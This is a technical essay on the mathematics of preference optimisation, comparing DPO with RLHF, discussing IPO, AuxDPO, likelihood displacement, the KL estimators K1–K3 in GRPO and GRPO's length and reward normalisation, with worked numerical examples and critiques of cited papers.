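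The agreement also holds only at the optimum, which training may not reach. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports an experiment on movie reviews in which a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO trained on the true reward. The paper concludes that DPO optimises the same objective more efficiently. At least PPO must have fallen short of the optimum, since no policy can earn a higher reward than the optimal one at the same distance.

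### One label per pair

Preference datasets often contain only one label for each pair, so the data look as if people always make the same choice. The average loss for the pair is then −log σ(β·m), which keeps falling as the margin m grows. Suppose β = 0.1 and people would choose y_w 73% of the time. The correct margin is 10, where this loss is 0.31, but the loss falls to 0.007 at a margin of 50 and 0.00005 at 100. It approaches zero only as the rejected response's probability, relative to the chosen one's, goes to zero. β is supposed to limit how far the policy moves from the reference, but here it affects only how quickly the loss falls.

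Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues made this criticism in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They argued that when preferences are deterministic or nearly so, DPO overfits the data and ignores the KL penalty. The labels in the movie-review experiment were deterministic, because the chosen response was always the one the classifier rated more positive. DPO still did well there, so the missing minimum does not always ruin a training run. Developers stop training after a limited number of steps, and conflicting labels on similar prompts can limit how large the margins grow.

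A reward model fitted to the same single labels also has no finite best fit, because its score gaps can grow forever. RLHF has a safeguard if developers stop fitting the reward model early: its scores are then finite, and the KL penalty limits the policy in a separate stage, whereas DPO fits the preferences and limits the policy in the same run.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a loss called IPO that gives the margin m a finite target of 1/(2τ), where τ is the weight of the KL penalty. IPO penalises the squared difference between m and this target. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, and increasing the margin past 5 raises the loss.

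### Responses that nobody compared

A related problem remains with IPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that both DPO and IPO control the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, but not the probability of each response. With too few comparisons, many policies minimise the loss equally well, and some of them are far from the reference policy.

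Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C one third each, and people compare only A and B, choosing A 73% of the time. At β = 1, a policy that gives A 72%, B 27% and C 1% minimises the DPO loss, but so does one that gives A 0.7%, B 0.3% and C 99%. These comparisons don't determine the score an RLHF reward model gives C either, but the KL penalty in RLHF applies to whatever the policy produces. If the reward model scores C no higher than A, the optimal RLHF policy produces C no more often than A.

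*Direct Preference Optimization* recommends sampling both responses from the reference policy, so the responses people compare are likely to be typical of the model. Developers often reuse public datasets whose responses came from other models. The paper suggests that they then first fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses, to bring it closer to the data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a version of DPO with a chi-squared penalty, which grows much faster than a KL penalty when a policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

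### Policies that cannot express the optimum

π* is the optimal solution over all possible policies, but a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so for most reward functions no setting of the parameters gives exactly π*.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO finds instead. Each policy has an implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref). Among the implicit rewards the model can represent, DPO picks the one whose predicted choices come closest to people's actual choices. As with a reward model that cannot fit the data, pairs that appear more often count for more, so the result depends on which comparisons the developers collected.

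Their example has three responses, a₁, a₂ and a₃, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third. Any change in θ that makes a₁ more likely relative to a₃ also makes a₂ less likely.

Suppose almost all the comparisons are between a₁ and a₃. People choose a₁ 73% of the time, and the policy can match that by setting θ to 1/β. In doing so it lowers the probability of a₂, the best response. At β = 1, the possible outcomes are:

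| | a₁ (reward 2) | a₂ (reward 3) | a₃ (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly a₁ against a₃ | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, mostly a₁ against a₂ | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

With the first kind of data, DPO reverses people's preference between a₁ and a₂ and leaves the policy worse than before training. More data or better optimisation would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited Bradley–Terry labels and a perfect optimiser. Better coverage would not help either. Song and colleagues had argued that DPO needs a reference policy that gives every response a reasonable probability, and here each response starts with a probability of one third.

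RLHF with the true reward cannot lower the average reward, whatever the policy class. The KL penalty is zero for the reference policy, so any policy that scores higher on the RLHF objective must have at least as high an average reward.

That advantage depends on having an accurate reward model, and reward models are limited networks too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi et al., 2025) compares RLHF and DPO under different limits on the reward model and the policy. RLHF has the advantage when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent π*, and DPO has the advantage in the reverse case. If both are too limited, either method can do better. The paper also constructs a case with limited data in which RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO, because the true reward has a simple structure that a separate reward model can exploit.

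### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy relies on the fact that RLHF ignores some differences between reward functions. In the example, a small change in θ from zero takes from a₂ exactly what it gives to a₁. Adding the same amount to the rewards of both therefore does not change which way θ should move. More generally, as long as the policy stays close to the reference, two reward functions lead to the same RLHF policy if their difference δ satisfies

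E[ δ(x, y) · ∇log π_ref(y|x) ] = 0

where the average is over prompts and the reference policy's responses. The remedy, AuxDPO, gives every response in the dataset its own adjustable number δ and adds it to the implicit reward inside the loss. A penalty keeps the average above close to zero, so the extra numbers can absorb only the part of the reward that would not affect RLHF.

In the example, subtracting 1 from every reward leaves 1, 2 and 0, which predict the same choices. These split into two parts:

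- −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can represent by setting θ to −0.5/β
- 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which the extra numbers can absorb

All three comparisons now fit exactly, so their frequencies no longer matter, and the policy moves toward a₂. The method is accurate only when β is large enough to keep the policy near the reference. At β = 10 it gives θ = −0.050, while the exact RLHF optimum is −0.053. At β = 1 it gives −0.5, while the optimum is about −1.0.

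Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often a model rated the correct or preferred response higher, using exam questions from MMLU-Pro and preference pairs from RewardBench v2. They trained the models on either part of the same benchmark or UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 comparisons. The two methods moved accuracy in opposite directions most sharply for the smallest model, trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench v2. Relative to the starting model, DPO lowered accuracy by 8%, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

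The size of the improvement is uncertain because two of the paper's tables are hard to reconcile. For the largest model, trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro, one table lists gains over the starting model of 8% for DPO and 14% for AuxDPO. The other lists overall scores of 25.4 before training, 27.1 after DPO and 39.3 after AuxDPO, which are gains of 7% and 55%. The test measures how a model ranks given responses, not the quality of what it writes. AuxDPO may help for the reason given or because its extra numbers make the fit more flexible, and these results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

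### When both responses become less likely

In Gopalan and colleagues' example, one response in a pair gains probability and the other loses it. Both can also lose probability, because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the chosen responses become less likely while the loss falls.

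A drop in the probability of a preferred response can be correct, depending on which responses gain probability. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses equal probability, their rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and β = 1. The optimal RLHF policy reduces the middle response's probability from 33% to 11%, although people prefer it to the worst one, because the best response gets most of the probability.

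Razin and colleagues trained small and medium-sized language models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred and rejected answers were both single tokens. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, on average over ten prompts, while "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the probability shifted to harmless variants such as "yes". Earlier work had attributed such drops to long responses, conflicts between training examples or limited model capacity. None of these is necessary, since the drops occurred with a single prompt and one-token answers.

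The cause is how a language model computes probabilities. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and has another list for each token, its unembedding. It scores each token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. Tokens whose unembeddings point in that direction gain the most, and the chosen token need not be one of them.

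A toy model with one number per token shows the effect. The number represents negativity, with "No" at 1, "Never" at 2 and "Yes" at −1. The hidden embedding starts at 0, so all three are equally likely. "No" is the chosen token and "Never" is the rejected one. The chosen token's number minus the rejected token's is −1, so training lowers the hidden embedding. When it reaches −1, "No" is 2.7 times as likely as "Never", which satisfies the preference. But the probability of "No" has fallen from 33% to 11%, and the probability of "Yes" has risen to 84%.

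For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score. To compute it, they add up the hidden embeddings over all the tokens of each response, multiply the two totals as above, and subtract the product of the chosen response's total with itself. They sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

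The most worrying result was that safety training with DPO made models refuse unsafe prompts less often. Razin and colleagues generated pairs of responses to these prompts from chatbots that already refused most of them. They labelled refusals as better than compliance and used a reward model to choose between responses of the same type. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, as similar in meaning as "No" and "Never". After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

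Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates instead. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, so displacement is probably often harmless there.

These results do not contradict the derivation of DPO. A pair of two refusals contains no information about compliance, so minimising the loss on that pair does not determine the probability of compliance. That probability depends on how the network generalises, which the derivation does not cover.

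### A disputed condition

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the DPO derivation relies on an unstated assumption. They present a theorem that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if the optimal RLHF policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The log ratio of those two probabilities equals the same log ratio under the reference policy plus the reward gap divided by β. The condition therefore fails if the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough.

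The derivation needs no such condition. It matches people's choices to the margin, which is the change in the log ratio, so the reference's log ratio can have any value. Take β = 1, a reward gap of 1 and a reference log ratio of −3. The optimal RLHF policy has a log ratio of −2 and so still favours the rejected response, which violates the condition. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better response 73% of the time and the other one 27% of the time. The losses are:

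| Policy's log ratio | Average loss over all labels | Loss if the better response always wins |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (reference policy) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| −2 (optimal RLHF policy) | 0.582 | 0.313 |
| 0 | 0.855 | 0.049 |

When the data contain both kinds of label, the average loss is lowest at −2, so DPO and RLHF agree even though the condition fails.

Yang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because their proof counts only one kind of label. To show that the condition is necessary, they take a pair that violates it, start from the optimal RLHF policy and raise the log ratio by 2ε. The loss then changes by

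p₀ · log[ σ(Δr) / σ(Δr + 2βε) ]

where Δr is the reward gap and p₀ is the pair's share of the data. This is negative, so they conclude that the optimal RLHF policy does not minimise the DPO loss. But the formula covers only the comparisons that the better response wins. It leaves out the ones that it loses, where the same change raises the loss.

The argument would also imply that DPO and RLHF never agree, which contradicts the other half of the theorem. The formula is negative for any reward gap and does not contain the reference's log ratio, so the result is the same whether or not the condition holds. For example, if the reference log ratio is 0, the optimal RLHF policy has a log ratio of 1 and satisfies the condition, but the one-sided loss still falls from 0.313 at a log ratio of 1 to 0.049 at a log ratio of 3. Yang and colleagues prove the other half using the full Bradley–Terry probabilities,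 so the two halves of the proof assume different data.

In a clarification in their appendix, they partly concede the point. They say there that the substitution in the DPO derivation is valid whatever the sign of the optimal policy's log ratio, although they say in the main text that it depends on the assumption. They instead base the condition on the claim that DPO pushes the log ratio toward infinity. This is the one-label failure that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had identified, and it makes DPO's solution differ from any finite optimum, including one that favours the preferred response.

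Part of the criticism still holds. DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference policy, so a policy can lower the loss and still favour the rejected response. Wills and colleagues give the same warning. In the example, both DPO and RLHF settle on a policy that is about seven times as likely to give the rejected response as the preferred one. This happens because both methods share the KL penalty, so neither guarantees that the preferred response will become the more likely one.

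Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of the pairs in one dataset violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. That figure is hard to interpret. The reward scores were probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale, because the average reward gap was only 0.02, which on that scale would mean that people choose the better response 50.5% of the time. The reference log ratios, by contrast, had a standard deviation of about 47. Much of that spread probably reflects length, because every additional token lowers the probability of the whole response. A model that writes long answers well can therefore still give any particular long answer a lower probability than a short, bad one.

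Their alternative, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for a higher log ratio on the preferred responses. To test it with a poor reference policy, they first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected responses from 20–40% of the data. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares chatbot answers, the length-corrected win rates were then 15–17% for the DPO models and 24–28% for the CPO models. With the ordinary reference policy and a different judge, the rates were much closer, at 25.1% for DPO and 26.6% for CPO. The results suggest that CPO's objective works better when the reference policy is poor. They don't show whether DPO matches RLHF, because CPO changes the objective that the two methods share.

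## The KL penalty in GRPO: a correct estimate with the wrong gradient

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO with the same intended KL penalty as RLHF and DPO, β·KL(π || π_ref), but its loss effectively applies a different one. The loss estimates the KL divergence correctly, but differentiating that estimate gives the wrong gradient, so monitoring the penalty's value during training does not reveal the error.

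### Three estimates of one divergence

Computing KL(π || π_ref) exactly would mean summing over every possible response, so programs estimate it from samples. The usual formulas come from a blog post by John Schulman, Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*. For a response y sampled from the policy, they are:

K1 = log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

K2 = ½ · [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]²

K3 = log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + π_ref(y) / π(y) − 1

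K1 applies the definition of the divergence to one sample. It is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative for a single response even though the divergence never is. K2 is never negative and is usually less noisy, but its average is wrong. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives that average as half the variance of K1 plus half the square of the divergence.

K3 is K1 plus a correction, π_ref/π − 1. Over the policy's own responses, the ratio π_ref/π averages one, so the correction averages zero and K3 still has the correct average. The correction is positive exactly when K1 is negative, so the two partly cancel, which reduces the noise. K3 is also never negative.

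The policy from the first section gives response A a probability of 0.8 and response B 0.2, while the reference gives each 0.5. The true KL divergence is 0.193.

| | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.55 |
| K2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.12 |
| K3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.20 |

K3 has the correct average here and about a third of K1's spread. However, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that K3's variance isn't guaranteed to be lower than K1's and can be unbounded. Responses that are very unlikely under the policy but still likely under the reference can inflate the variance, because π_ref/π is enormous for them. The paper proposes an estimator that computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each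 step, instead of using only the sampled token, and proves that its variance never exceeds K1's.

### What differentiation does to each estimate

Schulman's post is about estimating the value of the KL divergence, but training uses a gradient. RLHF traditionally subtracts K1 from the reward, where reinforcement learning treats it as a constant, while GRPO adds K3 to the loss and differentiates it. *DeepSeekMath* says that keeping the penalty out of the reward avoids complicating the calculation of advantages, which GRPO computes by comparing rewards within a group of responses. It justifies K3 as an "unbiased estimator" that is guaranteed to be positive, but both properties concern the value, not the gradient.

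When a program differentiates the three formulas for a sampled response, it gets:

∇K1 = ∇log π(y)

∇K2 = log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) · ∇log π(y)

∇K3 = ( 1 − π_ref(y) / π(y) ) · ∇log π(y)

K1's gradient averages zero, as the first section showed, so K1 in the loss adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference. The gradient that the program computes for K2 averages E[ log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π ], which happens to be exactly the gradient of the intended penalty, even though K2's average is not the KL divergence and the program omits part of that average's gradient.

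For K3, the 1 in the bracket averages out and leaves −E[ (π_ref/π) · ∇log π ]. The factor π_ref/π turns an average over the policy's responses into an average over the reference's, so this equals

−Σ π_ref(y) · ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref || π)

which is the gradient of the swapped KL penalty. Tang and Munos published all three results in June 2025, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same ones.

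The example confirms them. The intended penalty rises with the probability of A at a slope of 1.39. Differentiating K1, K2 and K3 gives average slopes of 0, 1.39 and 1.88, so only K2 gives the intended slope. The program ignores how the sampling changes, so it leaves out part of K3's slope. That part is K3(A) − K3(B) = −0.49, and adding it to 1.88 gives 1.39.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, describe the error as an approximation. The correct gradient multiplies ∇log π by log(π/π_ref), while K3 multiplies it by 1 − π_ref/π. These multipliers are almost equal only when the two policies are close. If the policy gives a response a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.001, the correct multiplier is 6.2 and K3's is 1.0. With the probabilities reversed, the correct multiplier is −6.2 and K3's is −499. K3's correction is therefore too weak for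 responses that have become much more likely than under the reference, and far too strong on the rare occasions when the policy samples one that has become much less likely.

### Restraint that comes from noise reduction

K1 in the loss restrains nothing, so all of K3's restraint must come from the correction. Tang and Munos make this explicit by giving the correction an adjustable weight λ:

log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + λ · ( π_ref(y) / π(y) − 1 )

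This estimator is unbiased for the intended divergence at every λ, because the correction averages to zero. Differentiating it gives λ times the gradient of the swapped penalty. That gradient disappears at λ = 0 and doubles at λ = 2, and a negative λ would push the policy away from the reference. The average value that the program logs is the same in every case.

Schulman set λ to 1 for convenience. Amini and colleagues give the formula for the λ that minimises the variance. In the example, this λ is 0.74, and it removes the variance completely because the estimate is then 0.193 for either response. Using 0.74 instead of 1 in a GRPO loss would also weaken the penalty by about a quarter.

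### What the swapped penalty does to the optimum

Both penalties are zero when the policy equals the reference, so the difference matters only once a reward moves the policy away from the reference. Suppose two responses have equal probability under the reference, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 0.1.

Under the intended penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β). The better response is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the worse one, which keeps a probability of about 0.005%. Under the swapped penalty, the optimum has a different form:

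π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( c − r(y) )

where c is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Here c is about 1.0525, so the better response gets 0.05/0.0525, or 95.2%, and the worse one gets 0.05/1.0525, or 4.8%. The worse response is about a thousand times as likely as the stated objective implies. The gap depends heavily on β:

| β | Worse response, intended penalty | Worse response, swapped penalty |
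|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 0.5% |

The intended penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so a response that the policy has nearly dropped contributes very little. With two equally likely reference responses, the divergence is at most log 2 (about 0.69), so at β = 0.1 the penalty is at most 0.07. Dropping the worse response raises the average reward by 0.5, which more than offsets the penalty. The swapped penalty averages over the reference's responses, so half its weight always stays on the worse response, and the penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability of producing that response approaches zero.

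Whether the difference is harmful depends on whether the reward model ranks the two responses correctly. If the worse response is dangerous and the reward model correctly scores it lower, a policy that gives it once in 21 attempts is much worse than one that gives it once in 22,000. If the reward model has scored the two responses the wrong way round, the swapped penalty offers some protection, because the policy still gives the good answer sometimes. A developer might choose the swapped penalty for that reason, but would need to retune a β that was set for the intended penalty.

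Tang and Munos checked the prediction on small problems with 100 possible responses and random rewards. Policies trained with K3 in the loss settled near the swapped optimum rather than the intended one. Larger samples brought them closer to the swapped optimum, which rules out noise as the explanation.

### Effects on later tokens

The analysis so far has treated each response as a single choice, but a language model writes token by token. The divergence between two models over a whole response is the expected sum of their divergences at each token. GRPO's loss introduces another error by applying K3 to each token separately, which ignores how an early token changes the divergences at later tokens.

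Suppose a policy writes two tokens. Its probabilities for the first token match the reference exactly, at 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. Its second-token probabilities also match after B, but after A their divergence from the reference is 1. The total divergence is therefore 0.5, and it rises with the probability of A at a slope of 1, so writing A less often would reduce it. A token-level loss gives a slope of 0 instead, because it compares only the first token's own probabilities with the reference's, and those match. It can still correct the second token, but it doesn't make the policy less likely to write A.

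The full gradient multiplies ∇log π for each token by the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end of the response. Putting K1 in the reward produces this sum, because reinforcement learning credits each token with the rewards from that token onward. Replacing K3 with K2 in a token-level loss gives the correct gradient for each token's own divergence but still leaves out the log ratios of later tokens.

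Even interpreting K3 as a swapped penalty is only loosely accurate. The true swapped divergence between whole responses would use prefixes sampled from the reference model, but GRPO samples from the policy. Tang and Munos therefore conclude that the token-level K3 loss does not yield even a partial gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

### Tests on language models

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for matching the correct answer. They plotted reward against distance from the reference policy, and using K3 in the loss gave much the same curve as using the correct gradient. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two penalties to agree.

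The results differed when they trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B one by minimising the divergence between them, which starts out large. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the intended divergence, while K3 made little progress. Including the effects on later tokens worked better still, especially with techniques to reduce noise.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset and used a program to check the answers. They put K1 or K3 in either the reward or the loss and tried β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The slopes below are for the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, where the correct slope is 1.39.

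| Configuration | Slope in the example | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 1.39 | Stable, with the best test scores |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the reward | −0.49 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | 1.88 | Stable, with lower test scores |

Only K1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient for the whole response. K3 in the loss gave a biased gradient, but training was stable, so bias alone doesn't predict stability. Shah and colleagues suggest that training stayed stable because K3 in the loss still minimises a genuine divergence at each token.

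They attribute the collapse of K3 in the reward to high bias and variance, but their formula for its gradient points to a more specific cause. For a single choice, putting K3 in the reward gives the gradient of the intended penalty minus that of the swapped one. This slope is negative in the example, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. K3 is 0.095 for A and 0.584 for B, so the program subtracts more from the reward of B, which has become rare, and makes it rarer. At a probability of 0.9 for A, the slope is already −2.25, so the push gets stronger as the policy moves away.

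K1 in the loss should have had no effect apart from adding noise. Llama's training was unstable at every β except 0.1, and Qwen's was unstable at two of the four values, although the paper's text and a figure caption disagree about which two. Liu and colleagues tried the same configuration on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, at β = 0.5, and its training looked almost the same as a run without a penalty. The penalty's expected gradient is zero in both experiments, so the difference is presumably in how much noise each training setup tolerated.

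Shah and colleagues compared the two stable configurations on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by these average margins:

| | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These gains are relative, so a rise in accuracy from 50% to 53.1% would count as about 6%. As a further check, the researchers put the same estimate, K3, in both the reward and the loss, which restores the missing part of the gradient. This combination beat K3 in the loss alone and did better on the science questions than any other configuration. Since the estimate was the same, this is good evidence that the gradient matters.

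The evidence is weaker on why the correct gradient gives better scores. The two penalties have different slopes, so the same value of β does not restrain the model equally under both. Lower values of β gave higher scores in both configurations, so some of K1's advantage may come from restraining the model less. In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, a model trained without any penalty did best. Shah and colleagues also measured how varied the models' responses were and how far the models had moved under the swapped divergence, but neither measurement explained the gap in scores.

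Training also went better with the correct gradient in other experiments. Liu and colleagues found that with K2 in the loss, their model stayed closer to the reference and its rewards varied less than with K3. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, trained diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly filling in masked text, to solve Sudoku puzzles. Rewards rose steadily with K2 in the loss, collapsed to zero with K1 and stayed low with K3. This was a harsher test of K3 than GRPO is, because they applied it to whole responses. If the reference's log-probability for a response exceeds the policy's by 10, the ratio inside K3 is about 22,000.

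### The missing importance weight

GRPO often reuses a batch of responses for several updates, so the samples come from an older policy, π_old. Estimating an average under the current policy then requires multiplying each sample by an importance weight, ρ = π/π_old. GRPO includes this weight in the reward part of its loss but omits it from the KL part. Zhang, Liu and colleagues pointed out the omission in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (May 2025) and proposed using ρ·K3 for each token.

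In December, DeepSeek's researchers adopted the same formula for a new model, described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). They reported that when the policy gave a sampled token a much lower probability than the reference did, the original K3's gradient put huge weight on making that token more likely. The resulting noisy updates accumulated, lowered the quality of later samples and made training unstable. K3's multiplier was −499 instead of −6.2 for such a token.

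The weight does more than account for old samples. It depends on the policy, so it has a gradient too, ∇ρ = ρ·∇log π. The product rule gives

∇(ρ·K3) = ρ · [ ( 1 − π_ref/π ) + K3 ] · ∇log π = ρ · log( π/π_ref ) · ∇log π

The terms with π_ref/π cancel, leaving the correct multiplier, log(π/π_ref), times the importance weight ρ. The correction therefore replaces the swapped penalty with the intended one, even for fresh samples, where ρ equals 1 and the weight doesn't change the value of the loss. *DeepSeekMath* used each batch for a single update, so its samples were always fresh, but the missing weight still gave it the wrong gradient.

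The repair works only if the program differentiates ρ. If the code treats ρ as a constant, as programmers often do with weights, the K3 inside the bracket drops out of the gradient, which is then the gradient of the swapped penalty again. Liu and colleagues' correction for old samples has the same problem with K3. They turn the penalty's gradient into a fixed multiplier, then apply the importance weight and PPO's clipping. This accounts for the age of the samples but keeps K3's multiplier of 1 − π_ref/π. They therefore recommend K2 in the loss or K1 in the reward.

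DeepSeek's researchers describe the gradient of the corrected estimate as unbiased. This is true for the divergence at one token, given the text before it, but not for the divergence over a whole response, because ρ covers only the current token. In the example with two tokens, the corrected loss still gives a slope of 0 for the first token. The text before each token also still comes from the old policy.

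A full correction for samples from an older policy would weight each response by the product of its token ratios. Shah and colleagues warn that this product is very noisy for long responses. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the current policy than under the older one, the product is about 21,000. A less noisy estimate may be preferable even if it is somewhat biased.

It is also hard to tell how much the correction helped, because DeepSeek's researchers introduced it alongside other measures to stabilise training. They add that a weak penalty, or none at all, can work better in some domains, such as mathematics.

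### The spread of K3 and the state of the libraries

Many projects adopted K3, along with its justification, from GRPO's pseudocode and open-source training libraries. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), published nine months after Tang and Munos's paper, still recommends K3 over K1 because it has lower variance and is never negative. It also prints K3's gradient with the ratio upside down, as 1 − π/π_ref.

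A widely used survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), now warns that K3's gradient is biased and repeats the recommendation to use K2. But its formula for K3 contains a similar error, printing π/π_ref in place of π_ref/π. With that ratio, the estimate in the example averages 0.167 instead of 0.193, so even the value is wrong.

Lambert describes a KL term in the loss as the standard implementation of GRPO, but notes that other versions exist. Shah and colleagues list the settings for the correct configuration, which puts K1 in the reward, in three libraries. Users of veRL and SkyRL have to switch it on explicitly, and users of OpenRLHF have to select K1 and leave the KL loss option off. A fourth library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL loss.

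Documentation can describe the estimate accurately without preventing the gradient error. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a reference page for the TorchRL library, warns that K3 is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the distribution being scored. For other tokens, K3 estimates neither direction of the KL divergence. The warning is useful for old samples, but a user could follow it exactly, differentiate the estimate, and still get the swapped penalty.

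Some developers avoid the problem by dropping the penalty. DeepSeek's researchers found this useful for mathematics. Dropping the penalty is easier to justify when a program can check each answer than when a fitted reward model supplies the score.

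## Normalisation in GRPO: how two divisions change what is optimised

Even when developers drop the KL penalty, GRPO's loss contains two divisions that the policy gradient lacks, one by the length of each response and one by the standard deviation of the rewards. These divisions change how much some responses and questions count relative to others, although both look like routine rescaling.

### GRPO's advantage and loss

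For each question, GRPO samples a group of G responses, o₁ to o_G, and scores them. In mathematics the reward R is usually 1 if a program finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the response gets the same advantage. Without the KL penalty, GRPO maximises the average over questions of

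(1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t min( ρ_i,t·A_i, clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i )

Here |o_i| is the number of tokens in response i, the sum over t runs through those tokens, and ρ_i,t is PPO's probability ratio for a single token. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so the gradient is

(1/G) Σ_i ( A_i / |o_i| ) · ∇log π(o_i)

The policy gradient would have R_i − μ in place of A_i/|o_i|. Subtracting μ does no harm. Because μ includes the response's own reward, subtracting it multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G, or 7/8 in groups of eight, and a slightly higher learning rate compensates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue for removing both divisions.

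### A tenfold difference per token

Suppose two wrong answers to the same question have 100 and 1,000 tokens, and both have an advantage of −1. GRPO multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by −0.01 in the short answer and by −0.001 in the long one. The policy gradient would use the same multiplier for every token in both. For right answers of the same lengths, the multipliers are positive, and GRPO reinforces each token of the short answer ten times as strongly.

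Suppose a model has made a mistake in its reasoning and can either stop at 100 tokens or ramble to 1,000. Both answers earn 0, so expected reward doesn't favour either. But GRPO penalises the longer answer less, so training makes rambling more likely. When the reasoning is correct, GRPO favours the shorter answer.

Dividing by length does not necessarily push the average length up or down. If a policy has one parameter that sets the length of its answers and a separate, independent one that sets how often they are right, the update to the length parameter averages zero, because the positive and negative advantages cancel at every length. The update to the other parameter is proportional to the average of 1/|o|, so it depends on the length parameter. Because this dependence runs only one way, the update fails the mixed-derivative test that Nota and Thomas applied to discounted policy gradients.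 With the length division, then, GRPO's update is not, in general, the gradient of any smooth objective.

### Growing responses and Dr. GRPO

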